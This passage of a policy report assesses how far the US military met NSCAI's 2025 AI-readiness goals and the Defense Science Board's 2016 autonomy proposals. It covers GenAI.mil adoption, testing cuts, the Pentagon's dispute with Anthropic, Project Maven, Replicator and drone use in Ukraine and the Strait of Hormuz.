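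Usage grew very quickly, though officials gave different figures. Emil Michael said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million by the following June, which was still less than half of the department's roughly 3.5 million people, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported a higher total. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributed that figure to a top defense official.

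Two million people cannot have used a platform in one week if only 1.7 million have ever used it. Mazol may have been repeating July's total, or the officials may have been counting different things. The number of daily users is the most useful of these figures for judging readiness because it leaves out people who tried the website once. Half a million daily users is about a sixth of the workforce, which is impressive after nine months but far from the "ubiquitous" use in NSCAI's definition.

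The figures also don't show what people do with the tools. The department built GenAI.mil mainly for office work. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, one official said the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used AI to write a set of operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks, work that usually takes nine to twelve months. That is a large time saving on real military planning. But it is a single example from an official with a program to promote, and nobody has published a comparison of the orders' quality. Fortune concluded that the value of the work was unproven.

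The armed forces have lagged well behind in supplying the data that models need, despite JASON's advice in 2017 to save and label them. In 2024 the manager of an Army program to supply trusted AI said the Army's data were "spread out all over the place" and unlabeled, according to Steckler. The chief technology officer of a Navy AI task force said the Navy captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced. In some cases the Pentagon pays for a system but neglects to secure the right to use the system's data, Kane and Chaudhry wrote, so it can't train AI on data from its own operations.

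Security approval also slows adoption, because certifying software as safe for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while leading models change every few months. Congress has told defense offices to accept one another's approvals, yet in a mid-2026 survey of the department's decision-makers, none reported an approval in less than six months. The department has moved faster with the largest vendors, and in May 2026 it went from allowing one vendor's models on its most secret networks to allowing models from eight. Stanley, the AI chief, now worries about a shortage of computing power and wants staff to choose models no larger than a task requires.

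### Research money

Defense spending on AI research fell far short of NSCAI's target of $8 billion a year. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, which was less than a quarter of the target and only a little more than it was spending when NSCAI reported. The comparison is rough, because the budget may list a missile or aircraft that uses AI under another heading. For fiscal 2026 the department separately requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That is more than the target, but much of it was to buy and develop unmanned aircraft, and NSCAI's target was for research.

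Congress appropriated about $1 trillion for defense in 2026, and $8 billion would have been less than 1 percent of that, so total funding was not the constraint. Part of the difficulty was how Congress approves the money. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before Groen, told Steckler that he once went to a House subcommittee to discuss the center's budget and left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes". The members wanted an accounting of every line, while Shanahan wanted room to experiment. Both positions were reasonable, since Congress is supposed to check how agencies spend money and a new office can't know in advance which experiments will work.

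The government fell further short of the civilian target. The Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated that federal spending in fiscal 2025 was only about a fifth of what NSCAI's schedule required. Catching up in fiscal 2026 would have taken a nearly tenfold increase while the administration was cutting research budgets. Yet AI advanced faster than the commission expected, because companies paid for the largest systems themselves. The shortfall may have left the country with less university research and fewer trained scientists, but it did not slow AI so much that the armed forces had nothing to adopt.

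### Buying and using new systems

In the second half of 2025 the Pentagon made some of the procurement changes that reformers had sought for decades. It abolished its slow formal system for setting requirements and gave single executives control over whole groups of related weapons. Congress included parts of two further reform bills in the fiscal 2026 defense act. Steckler warned that companies had at least been able to learn what the military needed from the old requirements process, despite its delays, and that the new executives would take on work that several specialized teams used to share. An Army history published in 2011 found that half a century of studies had recommended much the same reforms and produced only minor improvements.

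The wider government hasn't been good at learning from its purchases either. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and urged them to start collecting lessons from what they bought.

NSCAI had also made new ways of fighting a condition of readiness. In February 2024 the deputy secretary of defense announced a first working version of the joint network meant to connect all the services. GAO reported in April 2025, in *Defense Command and Control*, that the department still had no framework to guide its investment in the network or measure progress. Without doctrine and training, the officers in charge tend to rely on their own judgment. During fighting with the Houthi militia in Yemen in 2024, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about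 relying on it in combat, a defense official told Steckler. The Defense Science Board had predicted this kind of reluctance in 2016.

### Testing capacity

All three panels had asked for better testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Steckler puts the cuts at nearly 74 percent of staff and 80 percent of the budget, while Kane and Chaudhry say he cut the staff roughly in half and allowed seven days to do it. The larger staff figure probably includes contractors, since the order reduced the office from 94 government employees to 46 and also ended its contractor support.

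The services carry out most tests themselves, and the office reviews their plans and results. Testing therefore continued after the cut, but fewer people outside each program could object to a weak test. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. A second unit, the Responsible AI office under Stanley, began building clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026 and then lost staff to a resignation program and a return-to-office order.

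General-purpose models need more testing than the narrow systems they are joining. Testers can measure a tank-recognition program's errors on pictures of tanks, but a language model does many jobs, and its reliability varies widely between them. On HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up, leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department has no comprehensive standard tests of AI safety. It relies heavily on tests from vendors, who have an interest in the results.

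The government has acknowledged the gap but hasn't closed it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that called for AI to be reliable and controllable, but it named no office to ensure this and provided no money for it. The fiscal 2026 defense act had set deadlines for the Pentagon to create a protected environment for trying out AI, a team to evaluate models and a subcommittee to settle who was accountable. Kane and Chaudhry reported that by August all three deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had created none of the three. Of everything on NSCAI's list, the department was furthest from ready on testing, and it moved away from that goal by choice.

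### What Congress enacted

Congress was more receptive to NSCAI than the Pentagon's budget office was, though no single number measures how much of the commission's advice Congress adopted. The thirteen provisions that Representative James Langevin counted at the March 2021 hearing covered only the commission's proposals from the first quarter of 2020 and only one year's defense act. He was also counting provisions of law, not recommendations. One recommendation can need several provisions, and a provision can adopt a weaker version of what the commission wanted.

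In Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, Yll Bajraktari said the commissioners would now concentrate on getting specific proposals into the next defense act. That act created a commission to study reform of the Pentagon's budgeting, and the commission reported in 2024. In 2022 Congress gave the National Science Foundation a new directorate for turning research into technology, a much smaller step than the separate National Technology Foundation that NSCAI had proposed. Congress did not create the digital academy or the National Digital Reserve Corps, the part-time force of civilian technologists that ExecutiveGov mentioned.

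Congress most readily approved studies, committees and changes to reporting lines, and was slowest to approve new institutions with large payrolls. Counting what Congress enacted overstates what was carried out, as the three missing testing bodies show.

### The 2026 strategy

Nine days after the deadline year ended, Hegseth issued three memos. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) described them together as an agenda for AI at wartime speed. In the main memo (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth begins by citing a presidential order on keeping America's global dominance in AI. He then calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and predicts that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade.

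The strategy has seven "pace-setting projects". According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, they include GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, a project to write a guide to building AI agents for office work. Each project has one leader, who reports progress monthly to the deputy secretary and Michael, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). A Barrier Removal Board also meets monthly and can waive any rule that slows AI down unless Congress wrote it into law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department must adopt leading new models within 30 days of their release.

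This plan is more precise than NSCAI's, with named people and short deadlines, but it mostly measures speed. Hegseth gave Stanley's team 30 days to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" for the projects, according to Air University, an Air Force school. An office could score well on such a measure by quickly installing a tool that nobody relies on. The 30-day rule also fits badly with approvals that take a year, and program managers must follow it while meeting binding requirements in the fiscal 2026 defense act, as Courtney pointed out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

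The projects were due to give their initial demonstrations in July 2026, the first serious deadline. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed it and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. A delay of a few weeks is more awkward for a strategy whose main promise is speed than for a normal weapons program, where it would matter little. Without a status update, it is also hard to tell a short delay from a failed project.

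### The dispute with Anthropic

NSCAI's conditions for readiness did not include agreement with suppliers on how the military could use their models. In 2026 the lack of such an agreement became one of the Pentagon's most public problems with AI. The department had begun using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Anthropic would not agree to Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits.

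On March 3, 2026, Hegseth determined that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This designation lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts, usually because it fears spying or sabotage. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic called this contradictory. The Pentagon was then using Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran, so an immediate cutoff would have been hard to arrange whether or not the designation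 was justified.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March, according to Parloff. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court found in August that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation during a war. It upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

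On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, supported the government in court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if it means no harm, and that accountable officials should decide how to fight. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The legal dispute is over whether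 the government, which like any customer can take its business elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, may also treat the supplier's refusal as a security threat.

JASON's earlier concern about unverifiable networks came up again at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and that Katsas said the government could still worry that it was unpredictable. The same could be said of any large language model, including those the Pentagon kept. The judges also relied on the government's distrust of Anthropic itself, and that part of their reasoning distinguishes the company from its competitors.

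The panels had some warning of trouble with suppliers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing imagery with AI, and Google let the contract lapse. But Eric Schmidt complained to Congress in 2021 that willing companies could not find a buyer at the Pentagon. Anthropic had found a buyer there, and its product was already in service.

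The effect on readiness is mixed. Having eight approved vendors on the most secret networks makes the department less dependent on any one company. But Trump's June memorandum also requires the department to end contracts with firms that restrict how it uses their technology. Kane and Chaudhry think companies should not settle such policy questions, but they object that the rule favors vendors with the fewest limits while the Pentagon lacks the means to check what any vendor supplies.

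### Missed deadline or useful pressure

The Pentagon missed the 2025 deadline. A sympathetic reading is that NSCAI chose an ambitious date to make officials act, and that they got further than they would have otherwise. The best evidence for this comes from the first two years after the final report. The Pentagon created its new AI office nine months after the report, Congress adopted some of the commission's proposals, and the House ordered the workforce audit in which GAO measured the department against the 2025 date.

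The evidence that the deadline had an effect is much weaker for the surge that began in December 2025. GenAI.mil depended on commercial models that did not exist when the commission reported, and the administration that launched it justified its program with a new presidential order that revoked earlier AI policies. Pentagon staff were already using chatbots at home, so the department would probably have bought some by 2026 without any commission. The deadline may have helped to prepare the cloud contracts and offices that made the launch easier, but there is no way to test this.

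Schmidt funds the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* said the US military still risked being "outgunned, outsmarted, and outmatched" by China's and called for a new National Security Act, the first since 1947. The warning concerns the balance of power rather than the 2025 deadline, but it is hard to reconcile with a military that was nearly ready. It is also another claim of urgency, and Schmidt now has a financial interest in the response. He has since compared AI's effect on warfare to that of nuclear weapons, and he owns companies that make drones and interceptors used in Ukraine.

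NSCAI was right about one assumption behind the deadline, that by 2025 AI would be useful enough to justify years of preparation. Half a million people in the department now choose to use it almost every day, and in 2026 American forces used it to speed up thousands of airstrikes on Iran. Steckler found that this had brought neither strategic success nor a change in how the United States fights, and that most military AI still consists of narrow tools that help people sort data. The Pentagon was able to use AI in a war without meeting most of the commission's conditions, but mainly in the few offices that had started early.

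## Autonomous systems fielded since 2016

Armed forces have fielded drones in enormous numbers since the Defense Science Board's study, but people still steer most of them. Under the Board's definition, a drone that a soldier flies by video has little autonomy, and one that flies to typed-in coordinates is automated rather than autonomous. The number of drones in service is therefore weak evidence of whether the Board's expectations were right. Its proposals are a better test because they had purposes, costs and, in most cases, dates.

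| Board proposal (2016) | Nearest later program | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicles that find and destroy sea mines | Mine-clearing equipment for the Littoral Combat Ship, declared ready in 2023 | Drones did much of the searching in the Strait of Hormuz, but divers still entered the water |
| Minefield of mobile underwater weapons | Orca, a very large robotic submarine, first delivered in 2023 | No known minefield of this kind |
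| Drone teams and swarms for ground forces | DARPA's OFFSET experiments, 2017–2021 | Large trials, but troops mostly fly drones one at a time |
| Automated response to cyberattack | DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025 | Software can find and repair flaws; any live response is secret |
| Air attack plan in one hour | Air Force planning software and experiments | Some steps are much faster; no public test of a whole plan |

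Public accounts of these later programs do not credit the Board. Some of the work was already under way in 2016, as the Board acknowledged for mine clearing, so a program's resemblance to the study's recommendations doesn't show that the study led to it.

### Clearing sea mines

The Defense Science Board wanted the Navy to clear mines without sending anyone into the minefield. At the time, an underwater drone searched the seabed, people studied its data, and a second mission went out to destroy the mines they had identified. The Board proposed doing all of this in one trip. The drone would recognize a mine, a distant operator would confirm it, and a disposal robot would blow it up. After four years, the Navy was to hand the equipment to its 5th Fleet, which operates in and around the Persian Gulf.

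The Board assigned the project to the office that managed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters. The closest thing to a successor is the ship's own mine-clearing equipment, which includes a robotic minesweeping boat that had problems throughout testing, according to Breaking Defense (2022). The Navy declared the equipment ready for use in March 2023 without completing operational tests, according to *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a report published that year by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

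In June 2025 the Navy secretary certified that these ships could replace the older minesweepers and helicopters in the Middle East. The Navy ran no operational tests of the equipment that fiscal year, according to the 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. It also retired its only four minesweepers in the region, as Ceder noted in *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines* (2026).

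The Navy needed its new mine-hunting ships within months. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. On March 13 the test office reported that it still could not judge whether the equipment worked, because the Navy had not supplied enough data from its helicopter-borne mine hunters. Retired captains told Military Times that the new ships were less effective than the old ones (*The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East*, 2026). The captains had served on minesweepers and may have been partial to them, but the Navy had produced little evidence to counter their opinion.

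The clearance of the Strait of Hormuz began in April and took about four months. According to a Financial Times account relayed by Stephen N R in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz*, robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with sonar, mostly at night. When they found a suspicious object, divers could approach in an inflatable boat, attach a charge and detonate it. Robots could also destroy mines. The account reported no American casualties. Britain sent its own underwater disposal system in June, according to Schuler (2026) in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*.

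Drones had thus taken over much of the searching, as the Board wanted, but ten years after its study people were still swimming up to mines. The Navy apparently finds the drones useful. It had 50 of the small Lionfish model and ordered 82 more in November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*. It also has close to 90 of the Mark 18 Mod 2, the vehicle the Board had proposed to upgrade. In September, Iranian media claimed the capture of a drone with the design that vehicle is based on.

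The success of the clearance is harder to judge, because nobody outside the two militaries knows how many mines there were or can calculate what share the Americans found. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, announced in August that his forces had cleared the recognized shipping lanes, as Schuler reported in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The International Maritime Organization had estimated in June that Iran had laid about 80 mines. But the Financial Times found only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship, and analysts saw no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims.

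### Offensive mining

The Navy's Orca, a very large robotic submarine built by Boeing, resembles the mother ship that would carry the weapons in the Board's proposed minefield. The Navy wanted Orca partly for laying mines and received the first one in December 2023. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office had found that the program was at least three years late and $242 million over its original estimate. The Board's plan also required a group of weapons that would cooperate and choose targets, which was harder to develop than the transport. No public evidence indicates that the Navy has fielded such a group.

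Iran appears to have used a much simpler version of the idea. *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat in the strait on November 29, 2026. Central Command said the boat was trying to lay mines. Such a boat only has to reach the right place and drop its mines, so it doesn't need to recognize a warship.

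### Swarms for ground units

DARPA's OFFSET program came closest to the drone team and annual swarm games that the Board had proposed for ground forces. Its goal was to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. The program held six field experiments, the last at Fort Campbell in late 2021. Raytheon, one of the contractors, reported that a single operator had controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones.

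That swarm was larger than the Board's ten-drone team, but an experiment on a prepared site doesn't show that it would survive jamming and gunfire. The Pentagon still treats the problem as unsolved. In January 2026 it offered $100 million in prizes for software that would let a commander direct groups of drones in plain language, much as the Board had imagined soldiers doing through an earpiece.

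Meanwhile the department is buying simpler drones in bulk, and plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a 2026 competition (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Soldiers usually steer drones of this class individually. The Board wanted to use its games to learn what a mass of simple machines could do together. The department's repeated contests have a similar form, but they reward makers of good individual drones.

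### Automated cyber defense

Zenko had called automated cyber response the most notable of the Board's ten pilot projects. The Board wanted to build on Tutelage, which was already inspecting more than three million packets of network traffic a second. New software would identify ways to stop an attack in progress, check whether each was legal, and carry out those that were. Some of its sensors would be inside the attackers' networks.

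The most visible later program, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, tackled a different part of the problem. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA reported that in the final round, in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. This is strong evidence that machines can do much of the repair work, but it doesn't show that they can safely strike back at an attacker. US Cyber Command, which was to lead the Board's project, keeps its operations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the three-year deadline.

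### The one-hour air plan

The Air Force has improved parts of its daily attack planning since the Board set the one-hour goal. A software tool first used at its command center in Qatar in 2017 sharply reduced the time needed to match refueling tankers with aircraft, a job officers had been doing on a whiteboard. In a 2025 experiment, an AI program suggested ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. The general in charge said that not all of the program's suggestions were workable.

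Neither result meets the Board's goal of a complete plan tested in a realistic exercise. That goal may also have mattered less than it seemed. According to an analysis the Board cited, almost 80 percent of the targets struck in the Iraq war were outside the formal plan. For these, planners assigned aircraft to an area, and crews received their targets after takeoff. A faster daily plan would have helped with assigning the areas and with the planned targets. For the others, the important thing was the time between finding a target and hitting it, and the Pentagon has since made its best-known use of AI in that step.

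### Project Maven

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created Project Maven in April 2017 to train software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, because drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The Board had described the same backlog in 2016 and proposed processing the images on the aircraft, while Maven began with computers on the ground. Work had briefed the Board, but the backlog was well known, so he didn't need its study to learn of it. American forces were using the first version in the Middle East by the end of 2017.

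Maven later grew from an image-recognition project into a general tool for running operations. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, puts reports from many sensors on one map and lets an analyst who finds a target pass it to a unit that can strike it. A five-year contract signed in 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five major commands, according to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

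The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). A wider Maven license for the Marine Corps took effect on October 1 (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

The best-known figure on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reported that about 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, could roughly match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even half that saving would be remarkable. But the soldiers using Maven were in an exercise rather than a war, and they also had the benefit of twenty years of ordinary improvements in computers and communications.

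An officer in the same corps told Bloomberg in 2024 that the unit could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Those figures count all approvals, whether or not they were correct. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and less than 30 percent for Maven in snow. The software has probably improved since, but nobody has published a newer comparison from combat. If people approve targets nearly three times as fast, they have about a third as long to notice the software's mistakes. Records of the thousands of strikes on Iran that AI helped to speed up in 2026 could show the effect on errors, but they are secret.

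### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose and to help offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Because the plan specified a quantity and a deadline, August 2025 at the latest, it was much easier to check than the Board's call for immediate action.

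Funding for Replicator was uncertain from the start. In March 2024, officials planned to spend $1 billion on it over two years, according to Robertson's *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (2024). Ten days later, a spending bill provided $200 million, far less than Hicks had predicted, according to Albon's *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (2024).

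By August the Pentagon had signed contracts for 30 hardware and software efforts (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator*). In September it announced a second phase, for defending against small drones (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push*). Hicks left office the following January, and Robertson (2025) called the program's future uncertain in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

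Replicator missed its target of fielding thousands of machines in two years. Press reports around the deadline put deliveries in the hundreds, but the exact number is unclear because the Pentagon had kept many of the details secret. Two years is still fast for a department whose major weapons often take more than ten. The program struggled mainly because it tried to buy so many machines before the department had decided who would use them and how.

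The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, then reorganized again on September 30, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is to open by October 1, 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it by linking troops directly with the companies that make their equipment. Hegseth also announced new career specialties for people who work with autonomous systems. Both ideas resemble recommendations the Defense Science Board made in 2016.

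In October Hegseth asked Congress for an extra $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). That is fifty times Replicator's planned two-year budget. Because it was a request, it shows the department's ambition rather than money it could already spend.

Deliveries have increased too. In November the Pentagon said it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 "combat-ready" systems during the year, at a cost of about $782 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems, about 1,300 were attack drones, and a little over 100 were robotic boats and underwater vehicles. The total is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon exceeded Replicator's promise several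 times over. It also doesn't show how many bases the counter-drone systems protect, because one system can be anything from a large radar to a device that one soldier carries.

### Who got cheap drones first

The Board had written that it "should not be a surprise" when adversaries used autonomy against American forces. Its warning about cheap drones came true in October 2016, four months after the study was published, when a small Islamic State drone rigged with explosives killed two Kurdish soldiers in northern Iraq. The United States had been flying armed drones for fifteen years by then, but each cost millions of dollars, and its opponents were the first to use disposable ones widely.

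The Pentagon was slow to prepare for drone attacks. It put the Army in charge of countering small drones in 2019, and Replicator's counter-drone phase came five years later. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Most of the 24,000 counter-drone systems reached the Middle East only after the war with Iran began. In late 2025 Central Command received its first squadron of LUCAS attack drones, which an Arizona company had modeled on Iran's Shahed.

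The warning has also held up at sea. Peter Singer, who briefed the Board in 2015, told Newsweek that after two decades of drones in the air, nobody should have been surprised to see them at sea (*Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly*). He thought Iran was following the example of Ukraine, which had used explosive robotic boats to drive much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea.

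### Piloted and self-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been the largest test of cheap drones, and little of their effect there has come from autonomy. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found that of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, only about 10,000, or 0.5 percent, had AI guidance. The table compares these figures with the American ones.

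| Systems | Number | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Drones Ukraine bought in 2024 | Nearly 2 million | Mostly keeps itself steady while a person steers |
| Those with AI guidance | About 10,000 | Typically follows a target that a person has picked |
| Small attack drones the Pentagon plans to buy | About 60,000 | Mostly steered by a person |
| Attack drones sent to Central Command in 2026 | More than 1,300 | Can fly long distances to a set location |
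| US Navy Lionfish underwater drones | 50, with 82 more ordered | Navigates and searches the seabed by itself |

There is no reliable count of weapons that choose their own targets. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that Turkish-made Kargu drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person. Many journalists nevertheless reported the case as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

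Jamming has given both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to want autonomous drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the crew's skill. Bondar reported that software that guides the drone over the last stretch of its flight could raise the success rate from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. The higher figure may be too high, because developers benefit from reporting good results and crews may save their best drones for the easiest targets. Even half the improvement would make the software well worth its price.

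The Board had expected broken communications to make autonomy valuable, and Bondar's figures support that expectation. But Russian and Ukrainian troops also found a cheaper solution: trailing a thin optical fiber behind the drone. The cable can't be jammed, and the operator keeps full control. Its use shows that armies will choose a simple fix over autonomy when the fix works. However, the fiber limits the drone's range and can snag, so it won't replace guidance software everywhere.

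Russia and Ukraine both publish combat claims to influence voters, allies and the enemy. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country by truck. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Video and satellite images confirmed that the attack had succeeded, but Ukraine had apparently claimed about twice as many hits as it made. Reports like these can usually establish that a weapon exists and that someone used it. They are much less reliable as evidence of how often it works, because neither side publicizes its own failures, and less reliable still as evidence of how much it did autonomously.

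### The military balance

Cheap drones have changed how armies fight on land. Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Troops can no longer gather near the front without drones finding them. But Russia has similar numbers of the same kinds of drones, so neither army has gained a lasting advantage from them, and the front has moved slowly.

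AI has mostly sped up work that US forces already did, such as sorting images, approving targets and searching the seabed. Maven lets a small staff handle many more targets, which could matter a great deal in a war against China, where there would be thousands of targets. The war with Iran is a poor guide to how much it would matter, since American aircraft could have struck most of the same targets without AI, though more slowly.

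Low cost has helped the weaker side in the Strait of Hormuz. Michael Connell of the Center for Naval Analyses told Newsweek that robotic boats give Iran a relatively inexpensive alternative to crewed warships, many of which American forces had already destroyed. Iran can disrupt shipping without winning a naval battle, because shipowners avoid routes they think are dangerous. By September 2026, insurance for a typical supertanker could cost about $10 million, up to ten times the prewar price, according to Stephen N R, although maritime authorities had not confirmed that any ship had struck a mine.
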